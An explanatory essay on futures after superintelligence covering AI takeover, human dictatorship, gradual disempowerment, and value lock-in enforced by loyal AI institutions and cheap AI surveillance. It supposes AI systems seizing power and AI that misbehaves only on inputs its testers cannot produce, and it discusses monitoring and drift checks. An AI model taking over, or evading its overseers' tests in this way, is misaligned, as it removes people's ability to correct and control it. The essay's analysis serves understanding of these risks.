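# Humanity after advanced AI: lasting value lock-in, benign rule by superintelligence, and successor civilisations

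## What kinds of future could follow superintelligence?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best humans in all domains of thought. Nobody has built it yet. Most discussion of it concerns the danger that it would destroy or overpower humanity, but many other outcomes are possible. People might go on governing themselves with the help of superintelligent machines. One ruler might control the machines and use them to rule everyone else. A machine might govern humanity well, or a civilisation of other minds might replace humanity over generations. People would live very differently in these futures, some of which could last for a very long time.

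Several companies now name superintelligence as their goal. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on turning the company's aim to "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". It also quotes the founders of Safe Superintelligence Inc., who promise a single product, and lists Meta and Alibaba among the established firms with the same ambition. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a think tank that campaigns for limits on AI, claims that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta have declared that they are racing to "expert-level or superhuman AI", though expert-level AI would be much less capable than superintelligence.

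Forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive vary widely. According to Amadori and colleagues, some of those who expect the first builder to dominate the world give dates as early as 2026 to 2029. They also quote the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whose 95% confidence interval for superhuman intelligence was 5 to 20 years. Others expect slower progress still. The forecasting site Metaculus has a question about a milestone short of superintelligence, the first general AI system, which must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, among other requirements. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the median answer in February 2025 as mid-2030. By July 2026, Metaculus's own list of questions on general AI showed October 2032. The median had moved more than two years later in about seventeen months, which is some reason not to rely on any single date.

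### The basic terms

An AI system is aligned when it reliably pursues the goals intended by its designers or its principals (whoever it acts for). Those goals can be good or bad, so a system that faithfully helps a tyrant is aligned. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain decisive power against humanity's wishes. The usual worry is that a misaligned superintelligence would take over to pursue a goal that nobody meant to give it.

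A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Bostrom (2005) says this agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, and so would a democratic world republic or a friendly superintelligence that no other entity could thwart. Bostrom also allows for singletons without a ruler. All advanced cultures might converge on the same values, or a moral code might spread to everyone because its followers favour one another. In his account, a singleton can be good, bad or neutral.

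An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, by extinction or otherwise. *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes writers such as Carl Sagan and Derek Parfit, who argued for preventing extinction because it would end all future generations, from others who argued for preventing any catastrophe that would do civilisation significant long-term harm. It places a 2013 paper by Bostrom in the second group. On this wider view, people could live through an existential catastrophe in good health, for instance under a dictatorship that nobody can ever remove.

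### Who holds power, and for whom

The possible futures differ in who holds final power and whose interests the resulting order serves. Final power means the ability to overrule everyone else on important matters.

| Future | Who holds final power | Whose interests the order serves | A concrete case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Nobody | Nobody's | A laboratory-made pathogen kills every human being, and no other mind carries civilisation on. |
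| AI takeover | AI systems, against humanity's wishes | Whatever goals the AI systems have | A superintelligence disables the world's armies and turns its industry to an end that no human chose. |
| Human dictatorship | One person or a small group | The rulers' | A head of state uses an obedient superintelligence to disarm every rival, then governs through it. |
| Misaligned society | People on paper, hardly anyone in practice | Those of firms and agencies as organisations | Companies and ministries hand their work to obedient AI systems, and citizens lose first their wages and then their say. |
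| Benign control | A superintelligence | People's | A superintelligence keeps the peace, ends poverty and enforces strict rules that most people welcome. |
| Plural human-led order | Many people, through many institutions | Those of most people, as far as bargaining allows | Several democracies run their own AI systems and settle disputes under treaties that none can break alone. |
| Successor civilisation | AIs, digital minds or greatly altered descendants | The successors', and perhaps those of the remaining humans | Minds that run on computers come to outnumber biological people, who have fewer children each generation and finally none. |

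The misaligned society is probably the least familiar of these futures. Its economy, state and culture stop serving people even though no AI has seized power. Some researchers call this outcome gradual disempowerment.

The categories can overlap. "Takeover" describes how power changed hands, and "successor civilisation" describes who ends up with it, so a single event could be both. A superintelligence could also seize power against everyone's wishes and then use it kindly, which would be both takeover and benign control. The categories also don't divide neatly into existential catastrophes and other outcomes. Extinction is an existential catastrophe by definition, but a dictatorship is one only if it permanently prevents humanity from fulfilling its potential. People who agree on every fact about a benign ruler or a successor civilisation can still disagree about whether that potential has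 been lost.

It is also unclear whether the plural human-led order could last. Bostrom argues that a world with many independent powers at the top may be unable to solve certain coordination problems, such as avoiding a ruinous arms race or a scramble for space that wastes the resources everyone wanted. He thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form. *Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017), a popular book on the future of AI, raises a similar worry about competing groups of humans that each control a superintelligence. A group that believes its system is stronger has a motive to strike first, while a weaker group has a motive to take less care over control so it can catch up, and may lose control of its system. A plural order could then turn into a dictatorship or an AI takeover even if nobody wanted either.

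Nuclear powers have faced a similar temptation for decades, and fear of retaliation has helped to restrain them. The argument therefore depends on whether superintelligence would remove that fear. Those who expect the first builder to dominate think it would. Amadori and colleagues cite, among other reasons, new missile defences and cyberattacks that could disable a rival's means of hitting back. The case for an inevitable single winner is only as strong as these predictions about weapons that do not exist. Bostrom himself also points out that a bad singleton would lack the corrections available in a divided world, where a badly run state falls behind, loses people to emigration, picks up its neighbours' technology or sees a better example across the border.

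### Why alignment settles neither question

Even if engineers learn to make any superintelligence do exactly what its principals intend, very different futures could follow. If the principal is a general who wants to rule the world, the result is a human dictatorship. If the principals are ten thousand firms competing for market share, the result may be a misaligned society, even though every system followed its instructions. A parliament might tell a superintelligence to take over the government for everyone's good and accept no further orders, in which case an aligned system would hold final power, as its designers intended. Designers who valued digital minds above human ones could aim for a successor civilisation. Alignment does not strictly rule out even AI takeover, since a small group of designers could intend their system to seize power against everyone else's wishes.

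Tegmark calls one version of this the "enslaved god", a superintelligence that humans confine and use. The outcome depends on the controllers, who could create anything from a world without disease and poverty to a brutal regime in which they are worshipped and others serve for their entertainment. Even if the controllers start out good, he argues, their goals may change over a few generations into ones that are terrible for humanity as a whole. They would need a lasting system of government, whereas most human organisations fall apart within years or decades. It would have to resist both power grabs and fragmentation, and learn from outsiders without letting them (or the AI) rewrite its values.

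Much of the public debate about superintelligence leaves this out because it focuses on whether control is possible at all. Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three doctrines. In the dominance doctrine, the first actor to build superintelligence gains overwhelming power over all others. In the extinction doctrine, humanity loses control of it and dies out or is permanently disempowered. The replacement doctrine is milder. AI does much of the work that people do now, with large benefits and a risk of concentrated wealth and mass manipulation, but the economy and the balance between states stay recognisable. The first two doctrines share roughly the same forecast of how fast and how far AI will advance, but differ on whether its operators can keep it under control. Even if they can, most of the futures in the table would still be possible.

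*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that a good future depends on more than alignment. It rejects the view that humanity will either fail to align AI and permanently lose power, or succeed and then use AI to solve its remaining problems. One reason is that the humans who control superintelligence might use it to take over. Another is that some problems will arrive before aligned superintelligence does, and some solutions, such as agreements to share power afterwards, are feasible only while nobody yet has the upper hand. Fast progress makes this worse, because human deliberation would not speed up to match. The paper compares a century of technological change compressed into a decade to living through the years from 1925 to 2025 while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

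Superintelligent advisers might make up for the lost time, and the paper grants that their advice could help significantly. But advice helps only if the people with access to it want to ask the right questions and act on the answers, so the outcome still depends on who holds power and for whose benefit they use it.

### Two earlier lists

Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, summarises twelve possible futures from Tegmark's book, eight of which include a superintelligence. As a "benevolent dictator" or "protector god", it governs for human benefit, openly as the dictator and in hiding as the god. The "gatekeeper" intervenes only to stop anyone from building a rival superintelligence and otherwise leaves people to run things, well or badly. The "enslaved god" obeys its human controllers. The "conquerors" get rid of humanity, the "zookeeper" keeps some people alive and miserable, and the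 "descendants" replace humans after a graceful farewell. In the "libertarian utopia", humans, cyborgs, uploaded minds and superintelligences live side by side under property rights.

Tegmark's other four scenarios have no superintelligence. People share everything ("egalitarian utopia"), live under a surveillance state that bans certain AI research ("1984"), return to pre-technological life ("reversion"), or drive themselves extinct ("self-destruction").

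These scenarios differ in whether anyone builds superintelligence and, if so, how humans fare beside it. That makes the list vivid, and it captures cases that the two-question table handles badly, such as the gatekeeper, which has final power over only one matter, and the libertarian utopia, which is plural but not human-led. But the enslaved god scenario covers both a just world government and a sadistic tyranny, and superintelligence never arrives in "1984", the only scenario devoted to human oppression. The list also has no entry for the misaligned society. In the companion *Superintelligence survey*, Tegmark (2017) separately asked readers who should control a superintelligence and what a future civilisation should strive for.

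Baum and colleagues sort by something else entirely, the size of civilisation over time. Their four classes are:

- status quo trajectories, in which civilisation stays broadly as it is;
- catastrophe trajectories, in which it suffers serious harm, up to and including extinction;
- technological transformation trajectories, in which breakthroughs such as advanced AI put it on a fundamentally different course;
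- astronomical trajectories, in which it spreads beyond Earth.

They doubt that the status quo can last. The warming Sun will make Earth uninhabitable in a few hundred million to a few billion years, and they expect civilisation to die out or transform well before then.

The paper's figures suggest that humans could colonise billions to tens of billions of planets in the galaxy, and that about 10<sup>14</sup> years remain before the last stars stop shining. Growth on this scale would probably not stay exponential. If a civilisation already gets as much value as it can from each unit of volume and expands from Earth at a top speed *v*, then after time *t* it fills at most a sphere of volume (4/3)π(*vt*)<sup>3</sup>, so its value can then grow no faster than the cube of time. If the lives in question were bad, the same expansion would multiply misery, and the paper represents this case by flipping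 its curves to show negative values.

Baum and colleagues say little about who rules. They mention control by a small group, or by autonomous machines, mainly as ways life could become worse than no life at all. They also define "human civilization" as any civilisation that traces back to the present human population, including one led by robots that humans built, so they don't have to decide at each step whether the civilisation is still human. Under this definition, if humanity's own machines replaced it, the curve need not show a break as long as the machines' civilisation kept growing.

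Their scheme does include two things that the table lacks. One is collapse short of extinction, where survivors keep farming but lose industry and perhaps never recover it. The other is how long each future would last. A dictatorship that falls after eighty years would hardly show on a curve of this length, but one that could prevent its own fall might take up most of it. The difference between them is lock-in. Researchers define the term in competing ways, but it is roughly an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely for some important feature of the future.

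## Could AI hold a social order in place for millions of years?

Some researchers think advanced AI could make it possible for a social order to survive for a million years, though this sounds absurd given how long past regimes have lasted. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies conquered it, and Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years. The researchers think AI could make a difference because software doesn't age, people can copy it exactly, and an AI workforce might stay loyal in a way no human army or civil service ever has.

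For some time there was little written argument behind the idea. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, a 2021 post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky named lock-in as one of the weakest points in his series of essays on why this century could matter more than any other. He called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and had no in-depth technical report to support it, only some informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel. A year later, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) gave a fuller argument in *AGI and Lock-in*, setting out what it would take for AI to keep a set of values in power for millions or even trillions of years. They argue that this is technologically feasible, but say little about how likely anyone is to try it.

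### What counts as lock-in

*The precipice* (Ord, 2020) uses lock-in to classify existential catastrophes. Lock-in here means that key aspects of a civilisation's future have become "almost impossible to change". Humanity could get locked into a world without people, without civilisation, or with a civilisation that survives in a terrible form.

Riedel (2021) defines lock-in more narrowly in *Value lock-in notes*, which considers whether a stable, goal-directed AI could permanently fix its own goals. In his definition, values are locked in once an AI singleton holds them stably, and the lock-in is global if it covers all life that originates from Earth.

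Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in by probability instead. A feature of the long-run future becomes locked in at a certain time if it was notably uncertain beforehand and far fewer possibilities remain likely afterwards. Suppose ten religions each have a 10% chance of dominating the distant future, and after the founding of some AI-run state one of them has a 99% chance. The religion of the distant future is then locked in, even though the other nine are still possible. The probabilities are those an imaginary observer would assign after watching millions of civilisations like ours, while still being unable to predict chaotic things such as the weather or the exact DNA of future people.

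On this definition, extinction is a lock-in event. So is the departure of many independent groups into space in different directions, if nobody could ever coordinate them again. Global value lock-in happens when all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller range than was possible before, and are very unlikely to adopt any others. Lock-in needn't last for ever, since the term as used here covers anything that lasts at least millions of years and makes a substantial difference to how good the future is.

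The definitions classify some cases differently. Suppose an empress who never ages commands an obedient superintelligence. She could abolish the state religion with a single order, but she never will. Under Ord's definition, whether the religion is locked in depends on whose abilities count, since change is impossible for her subjects and easy for her. Finnveden and colleagues avoid his definition for this reason. The problem gets worse if the ruler is an AI system designed to dislike certain changes, because it's hard to say whether such a system is "able" to make them. Under Riedel's definition, the answer depends on whether the empress and her superintelligence together form an AI singleton. Under the probability definition, the religion is clearly locked in.

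*Persistent Path-Dependence*, from the research group Forethought, raises a similar objection to definitions based on the impossibility of escape, which leave out powerful agents who shape society in a certain way. Ord's own account also seems to need the wider notion, because one of his unrecoverable dystopias is a world that its people want because they are misguided, and perhaps only their own opinions keep them there.

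A different case favours Ord's definition. A world republic could have debated its values for ten thousand years and still let anyone challenge them. A good enough argument would change its laws, but nobody expects to hear one. This republic isn't locked in under Ord's definition, because it could change whenever it found a reason to, but under the probability definition it is as locked in as the empress's realm. Finnveden and colleagues admit this drawback of their definition, which doesn't distinguish a rash decision to impose one person's current best guess from the settled view of a society that has thought hard and would still listen. Riedel's definition has the same drawback if the republic is a singleton run through AI, since the republic's values are in fact stable.

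The probability definition is therefore the best of the three for working out what AI makes possible, but it can't be used to judge whether a given lock-in is bad. It also covers cases with no singleton, which Riedel's definition excludes. The world's values might settle without deliberate effort, for instance if people stopped dying of old age, no major technologies remained to be discovered, and AI systems could serve any set of values equally well, so that no values outcompeted the rest.

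### Why earlier orders fell

No government has ever come close to lasting that long, which is an obvious reason for doubt. Finnveden and colleagues respond by asking whether each cause of past collapses would still operate.

Foreigners have ended many states by invading them, but they can also unsettle a state without fighting. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, then rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A world government would have no foreigners to fear or envy. None has ever existed, but the technology to run one is quite recent, so its absence so far is weak evidence against one emerging later.

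A ruler's death can also end the order he imposed. The pharaoh Akhenaten stopped the worship of all Egyptian gods except Aten and built monuments whose names promised that they would stand for ever. After he died, the old religion gradually returned and Egyptians demolished many of the monuments. Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, so an end to ageing wouldn't by itself make most regimes last. AI officials would do more to make regimes last, since they wouldn't age and backup copies would also protect them from assassins.

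New technology can change which values spread. Farming brought larger groups of people together and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. This source of change would run out at technological maturity, when essentially all major technologies have been discovered. It might stop mattering earlier if one coalition already had overwhelming power and as many loyal AI systems as it wanted, because no invention would then plausibly help a powerless group with different values overtake it.

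They give one exception, an institution that wants to keep power, obey the wishes of a human population, and leave that population's beliefs alone. If a new technology would lead the people to want a different government, the institution has to give up one of these goals.

Finally, people rebel. Most coups need soldiers or security forces to join in, or at least to stand aside. AI systems that shared the government's goals would do neither, so an uprising could succeed only by defeating them.

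The authors don't claim that this list is complete. They use it to show that past instability isn't strong evidence about a future with very different technology, and it does show that. But each cause would lapse only under some further condition, such as a unified world or a reliably loyal AI workforce. Whether those conditions could hold together for a million years is a separate matter, and the case for it rests on three premises:

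- people could store detailed values far into the future without losing any information;
- with enough investment, they could build AI institutions that would competently and faithfully pursue those values;
- if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, nothing would disrupt it for at least millions of years.

All three assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the authors define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. The argument doesn't assume superintelligence, so it requires less capable AI than many of the futures in the table above.

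### Storing values without loss

Written documents preserve values badly because they're too short. Nobody can find out what the people who wrote the Bible would have thought about a moral problem raised by modern technology, since they didn't record enough of their views. Finnveden and colleagues expect future founders to do better by storing whole minds. A founder could leave behind a whole-brain emulation, a working copy of their brain in software, which later generations could start up and question. Without emulations, founders could spend years explaining their values to an AI system, going over edge cases until it could predict their answers, and then store the AI.

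This would work for many kinds of values. The paper's examples include making all future decisions democratically, banning certain weapons of mass destruction, honouring a particular religion, and always doing what some group of people would have wanted. It wouldn't work for every value, because some people value not locking things in.

Stored data decays, and this is where digital error correction comes in. The simplest method is to keep several copies, compare them regularly and replace any that disagree with the majority. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration. Suppose that each copy of a founding document has a 1% chance of being corrupted in any century, that copies fail independently, and that at the end of each century custodians restore every copy to match the majority. With *n* copies (an odd number), the scheme fails if more than half go wrong in the same century.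 If *p* is the chance that one copy fails, the probability of this is

P(failure) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*<sup>*k*</sup> (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−*k*</sup>, summed over every *k* greater than *n*/2,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* copies out of *n*. For five copies the largest term is 10 × 0.01³ × 0.99², or a little under 1 in 100,000.

| Copies | Chance of failure per century | Chance of failure within a million years | Chance of failure within a billion years |
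|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically certain | Practically certain |
| 3 | 3 in 10,000 | 95% | Practically certain |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 9% | Practically certain |
| 11 | Just under 5 in 10 billion | About 4 in a million | 0.4% |

Going from five copies to eleven roughly doubles the resources needed and makes failure more than 20,000 times less likely. Reducing the risk by another factor of 20,000 would take only a few more copies.

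This result holds only if the copies fail independently. Suppose each century also brings a 1 in 10,000 chance of an event that corrupts every copy at once, such as a global war or a fault in the software that compares them. Then the chance of failure per century is at least 1 in 10,000, however many copies there are. Over a million years, or 10,000 centuries, the chance of at least one such event is about 63%. To bring that down to 1%, the custodians would have to make such events a hundred times rarer.

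In the online discussion of Finnveden and colleagues' paper, the economist Philip Trammell asked how much storage it would take to keep a petabyte (a million gigabytes) safe for a billion years, and Finnveden replied with a more realistic estimate. He started from a reported failure rate for computer memory of about 1.5 × 10<sup>−11</sup> per bit per day, and assumed that a machine resets all copies of each bit to their majority value once a day. A bit with no duplicates would have only a 0.4% chance of surviving. With three copies of each bit, the petabyte would still have roughly a million errors. With five, the whole petabyte would have about a 99.99% chance of surviving.

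He then allowed for earthquakes and careless deletions. If a stored copy of the whole petabyte has a 0.1% chance of being lost on any day, and custodians replace it within a day, there is about a 99.96% probability that at least one of five copies in different places is always working. Storing each original bit five times at each of five sites takes 25 petabytes in total.

Trammell wondered whether a civilisation that gave up 24/25 of its storage to redundancy would lose out to less careful rivals. Finnveden agreed that this would be a serious handicap if every bit needed such protection, but thought a civilisation might need it only for a few crucial files, such as the minds of its main decision-makers. His estimate also depends on the civilisation keeping the power on and replacing worn-out hardware, since a drive left alone for a billion years would lose its magnetism.

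Computers have to process data as well as store it, and an error in one step can spread to the next. The usual remedy is to split the work into parts, run each part several times on different hardware, and pass on the most common answer. If a computation has *w* steps, the extra hardware needed to keep the error rate constant grows only with the logarithm of *w*, so even enormous computations remain practical. All these methods work on digital data, which almost all current AI systems use.

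### Keeping AI institutions faithful

Storing a goal perfectly is useless if nobody acts on it. The second premise therefore requires that designers can give AI systems the intended goals and that the systems keep them.

The most obvious objection to the premise is that nobody yet knows how to align very capable AI reliably. Finnveden and colleagues reply that the founders of a lasting order would face an easier version of the problem, since human-level AI would be enough. A dominant institution could also ban unaligned systems. Its own systems then wouldn't have to compete with them, so its engineers could use slow and expensive methods, such as spending years studying the internal workings of a single system. Nor would the AI's values have to match the founders' exactly. A group might well prefer one slightly imperfect handover of its values to an AI over an endless series of imperfect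 handovers from parents to children.

This makes the problem easier only for an institution that already dominates. Before any institution does, developers may be racing one another, and the authors accept that if nobody solves alignment before AGI is in wide use, there may be no time to solve it afterwards. They think the likely result would be rule by misaligned AI systems, although people could also agree not to build such systems. They don't examine whether rule by misaligned AI would also be stable. The alignment objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that humans could lock in an order of their choice, but little reason to expect that lock-in would be avoided.

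Even a well-aligned AI's values might change over time. People's values shift when they go hungry, grow old, feel social pressure or hear a new argument. Many of these shifts probably helped our ancestors survive, and designers might be able to leave them out of an AI. But an AI that acts in the world has to keep learning, and that learning could change its goals. If the goals were stored in a separate file that learning never changed, error correction on that file would prevent this, but human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and AI values may be too.

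Error correction only guarantees that a machine stores data and runs programs correctly, so it can't stop an AI from reasoning its way to a new goal. The concepts in an AI's instructions may also be unclear in new situations. An AI instructed to protect all citizens might one day have to decide whether a software copy of a citizen is also a citizen, and its instructions may not settle the question.

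An institution may have several ways to stay on course even if some of its AI systems drift. For example, an institution might exist to enforce a permanent ban on weapons of mass destruction. Forty thousand years after its founding, an engineer might invent a mining machine that could also flatten a city.

The institution could start up an AI system as the founders left it, with no time to drift, and ask it for a ruling. The system would need to learn enough about the modern world to understand the question, and whoever briefs it could slant the answer, perhaps without meaning to. So the institution could start several copies, brief each one differently, and let some of them comment on how to brief the others. The copies would then discuss the question together. If they disagreed, the institution would learn that the answer depended on the briefing.

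Everyday work needs safeguards that use fewer resources. An AI that inspects factories doesn't need a long memory, so the institution could often reset it to a well-tested state. An AI researcher that has to think about one subject for years can't be reset every week, but other systems with less exposure to the subject could supervise it and approve each new idea. They might not be able to judge every step, but they could stop anything catastrophic.

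To correct for random drift, the institution would put the same question to many AI systems with slightly different histories and follow the most common answer. If a few systems had drifted in unrelated directions, the rest would outvote them, as with the copies of the founding document.

The last safeguard is to limit what the systems may think about. If a kind of argument tends to change their values, the institution could keep them away from it and accept a worse but tolerable decision whenever the argument would have been relevant. At the extreme, it could end all progress in philosophy, or even stop technological and social change, so that the systems never had to apply the founders' values to anything new. This would remove most of the need to learn, but it might leave the civilisation stuck on Earth when the planet became uninhabitable.

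All of this depends on being able to tell when a system has drifted. Testers could put copies of an AI into simulated crises and keep it unsure whether a situation was real. But an AI might behave badly only when it sees something its testers can't produce, such as the two prime factors of an enormous number. The AI could easily check the factors by multiplying them, but testers may be unable to find them. One proposal is to supervise the system more closely whenever it receives an unprecedented input, and to use tools that read its internal computations. Those tools are still limited, although AGI systems could do much of the work of improving them.

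Wei Dai raised a harder objection in the online discussion of Finnveden and colleagues' paper. He imagined a civilisation that has locked in the goal of producing as much pleasure as possible. One of its AI systems finds an argument for a new way to make pleasure that seems twice as efficient. The AI is convinced only because of a flaw in its reasoning, and the new method produces something other than pleasure. Every other AI has the same flaw, so they all accept the argument.

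This is the shared failure from the storage example, but much harder to detect. Fresh copies would make the same mistake, and a vote would be unanimous. Varied histories and briefings help only if they lead some of the systems to reason differently. Finnveden largely agreed, and said that civilisations that keep thinking about their values will have to ask whether their thinking is reliable. He guessed that a competent, open-minded civilisation that aimed at the truth and had plenty of time would probably succeed. He suggested that a civilisation that wanted to avoid the risk entirely could limit most AI systems to narrow jobs, let a few work on engineering, and let none do anything like ethics, though he added that this "seems like a bad idea".

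Dai doubted the line would hold, because new technology often raises philosophical questions about how to use it safely. He also thought feasibility was the wrong thing to argue about, because the only workable method of lock-in might throw away 99% of the future's potential value.

Free inquiry might also lead every civilisation to roughly the same values. In that case, as the paper acknowledges, only institutions that refused to think about certain questions could keep very different values.

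Together, the safeguards give strong reason to think that random drift can be prevented. They're much weaker against an error that every system makes for the same reason, and the one clear remedy, banning the dangerous kinds of thinking, could mean giving up a great deal. The paper concludes only that an institution could "more likely than not" practically eliminate the internal sources of drift it wanted to remove.

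### Preventing disruption from outside

The third premise concerns what Finnveden and colleagues call a dominant institution. It has military and economic power that nobody can contest, can make as many reliably aligned AI systems as it needs, and will try to keep its power for as long as possible. They don't explain how it would come to exist, beyond supposing that most of the world's powers agreed to create it.

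Local disasters wouldn't threaten it, since it could keep copies of everything it needed all over the Earth, but global ones might. Ord estimates that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. That matches the shared risk in the storage example, so an institution as fragile as present-day humanity would probably not last a million years. But an AI civilisation should be much hardier. Large asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions endanger people mainly because dust blocks the sun and crops fail. Machines could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the sky cleared, and ordinary diseases wouldn't affect them.

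Human opponents could try to bring the institution down by refusing to cooperate or by attacking it. Refusal would achieve little if AI systems produced the energy, ran the factories and commanded the army. To prevent attacks, the institution could in principle use AI to watch everyone all the time.

The authors argue that using AI to watch everyone, and so keep a social order in place, could be affordable. They report that in 2022, about $10 an hour would rent enough computing power to match or exceed a human brain. At that price, watching one person around the clock would cost about $88,000 a year, and watching eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion, several times the world's economic output. Their claim therefore depends on cheaper computing. Computing prices have historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 every decade. Two decades at the slowest rate would bring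 the annual cost down to about $2,400 per person, and the authors also expect AGI to make society much richer.

They suspect that far less surveillance would be enough. The institution would have to stop others from acquiring weapons that could challenge it or destroy everything it had, and from escaping into space to build a rival civilisation. It might not even have to censor ideas. Dictators fear ideas because their soldiers might come to believe them, but an institution with reliably loyal AI systems wouldn't face this risk, unless some arguments could change the AI systems' values too. It also wouldn't have to deny people a say in government, since an institution that no one could overthrow might still change its policies whenever the population voted to.

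Their main uncertainty is about cybersecurity. An attack may do much more damage in a centralised world than in a divided one. If every AI official ran the same software, a single hidden flaw might expose them all, and an enemy could be looking for it. Running different software on different officials would give the institution some protection, but each new design would need its own tests for loyalty.

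### Millions of years or trillions

Finnveden and colleagues think the arguments for two of their three premises, about storing information and preventing disruption, "seem solid". They're somewhat less certain of the remaining premise, that AI systems could be aligned and would then stay aligned. They know of many reasons why AI could have more stable values than people, and of no credible objection to total stability, but they can't show that they have ruled out every possible source of drift.

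They are especially confident about timescales of millions of years, because a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for that long without economic growth or new technology. They think it would be quite easy to avoid changes in values if the civilisation's rulers were willing to give up both.

Such a civilisation couldn't last for trillions of years, or even several billion, because the Sun is warming. To outlive the Earth, a civilisation would need considerably better technology than we have, so it couldn't have stopped all progress too early. Settling a few neighbouring solar systems would be enough, and messages between them would take only a few years. If it spread across the galaxy, each colony could carry the same protected values, along with rules agreed in advance for settling differences when colonies met again. Physics adds a further risk. The universe is only about 13 billion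 years old, and people have studied it scientifically for only a few hundred years, so nobody can be very sure what will happen in the next trillion.

The authors consider alien civilisations the most likely thing to disrupt an order that is otherwise locked in. Aliens could be at least as strong as the institution when the two first met. If defence is much easier than attack in space, each side could keep the territory it already held. Otherwise, the authors think the outcome is unpredictable. The best models they know of suggest that the first meeting is probably billions of years away, even if aliens are fairly common, so it shouldn't affect the next few million years. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of space will have put all but a few dozen of the nearest galaxies out of reach. An institution that controlled its own cluster of galaxies by then would never meet outsiders again.

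Leaving aliens aside, the authors think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years. They're more confident that this is at least plausible, meaning that it deserves a probability of at least 20%. Both figures are their own judgments about what AGI would make feasible.

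## How likely is it that early choices settle the long-run order?

Even if a social order could last for millions of years, the choices people make in the next few decades might not decide which order it is. The effects of most choices fade with time. A new bridge changes who trades with whom for a generation or two, but later roads, wars and migrations outweigh its effect, and after a thousand years nobody could tell whether it had made the world better or worse. People often raise this point, called the wash-out objection, against attempts to improve the very long-run future.

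Many who doubt that early choices have lasting effects make an exception for extinction. They conclude that we can help the distant future by preventing extinction, but not by trying to make a surviving civilisation better. The philosopher William MacAskill argues against this in *Persistent Path-Dependence*, his 2025 essay for Forethought. He first questions whether extinction is such an exception. If humans died out and most other mammals survived, he thinks it more than 50% likely that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation. Even if all life on Earth ended, he puts the chance that aliens would one day settle our part of the cosmos at around 50%. On these estimates, preventing extinction would more often affect who lives here than whether anyone does.

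AI takeover is an even harder case for the objection, because the AI systems would probably build a civilisation of their own. Anyone who thinks preventing takeover does lasting good already believes that an event this century could permanently make civilisation better or worse. MacAskill sees no strong reason to believe this about takeover but not about whether the United States or China comes to dominate the world.

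A thorough sceptic could reply that nobody can predict the long-run effects of either. To answer that, MacAskill needs examples of lasting conditions that people could soon bring about. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) had already treated long-run influence as a choice among persistent states, some of which don't involve extinction. An online post, *possible misconceptions about strong longtermism*, calls them "attractor states" and points out that people can steer towards one without forecasting the far future, as long as they know that it is within reach and tends to last.

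### Why change might slow down

MacAskill accepts that civilisation has been in constant flux so far, but he compares it to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles into a slot. The comparison shows only that flux can end, so he describes several developments that might end it, in addition to the AI-enforced institutions discussed in the previous section.

One way early choices could become permanent is through immortality. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. The copies matter more than the long life, since most dictators seem to fall for reasons other than old age, and a ruler whose soldiers are copies of himself would have much less to fear from a coup. A 2005 post on the economics site Econlib argued that a totalitarian regime's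 survival depends chiefly on succession. It therefore identified two main dangers, which were technology that solves the problem of succession and movement towards world government, which would leave no freer countries to demoralise a regime's future leaders.

Even rulers who die could choose the values of those who come after them. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems whose preferences people have designed, and thinks parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator could then have citizens designed to support him sincerely, and would not need mass surveillance. Democracies might also lock in their values this way unintentionally. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science usually advances because older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If moral progress works similarly, it could end when a generation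 designs its successors to share its morals.

It's unclear whether designed minds would keep the values they were given. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has published a post on the hypothesis that an AI system that starts out aligned will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if its developers select for alignment each time, because their tests are fixed and unreliable. According to the post, this doesn't always happen. Where it does, a population of designed minds would slowly come to want something its designers never chose.

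Self-modification would let people make their own values permanent. Someone who lives for ten thousand years has plenty of time to change their mind, and might fear doing so. With precise enough control over a brain or a digital mind, a religious zealot could make himself so certain of his faith that no evidence would ever change his mind. MacAskill expects that ordinary people might feel pressure to do something similar, such as proving their loyalty by making themselves unable to sympathise with views their community finds abhorrent. Some preferences would also last because they include a wish to keep them. For example, a person who chooses to obey a certain teacher, and to keep wanting to obey him, is unlikely ever to undo the choice. These changes would affect the distant future mainly if the people who made them also held power for a very long time.

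Change also comes from outside, when an invention or a rival upsets a ruler's plans. Inventions would stop upsetting plans at technological maturity, and MacAskill expects discovery to slow before then, as fewer major inventions remain. Advanced AI would also make better forecasts, so fewer rulers would lose power by mistake.

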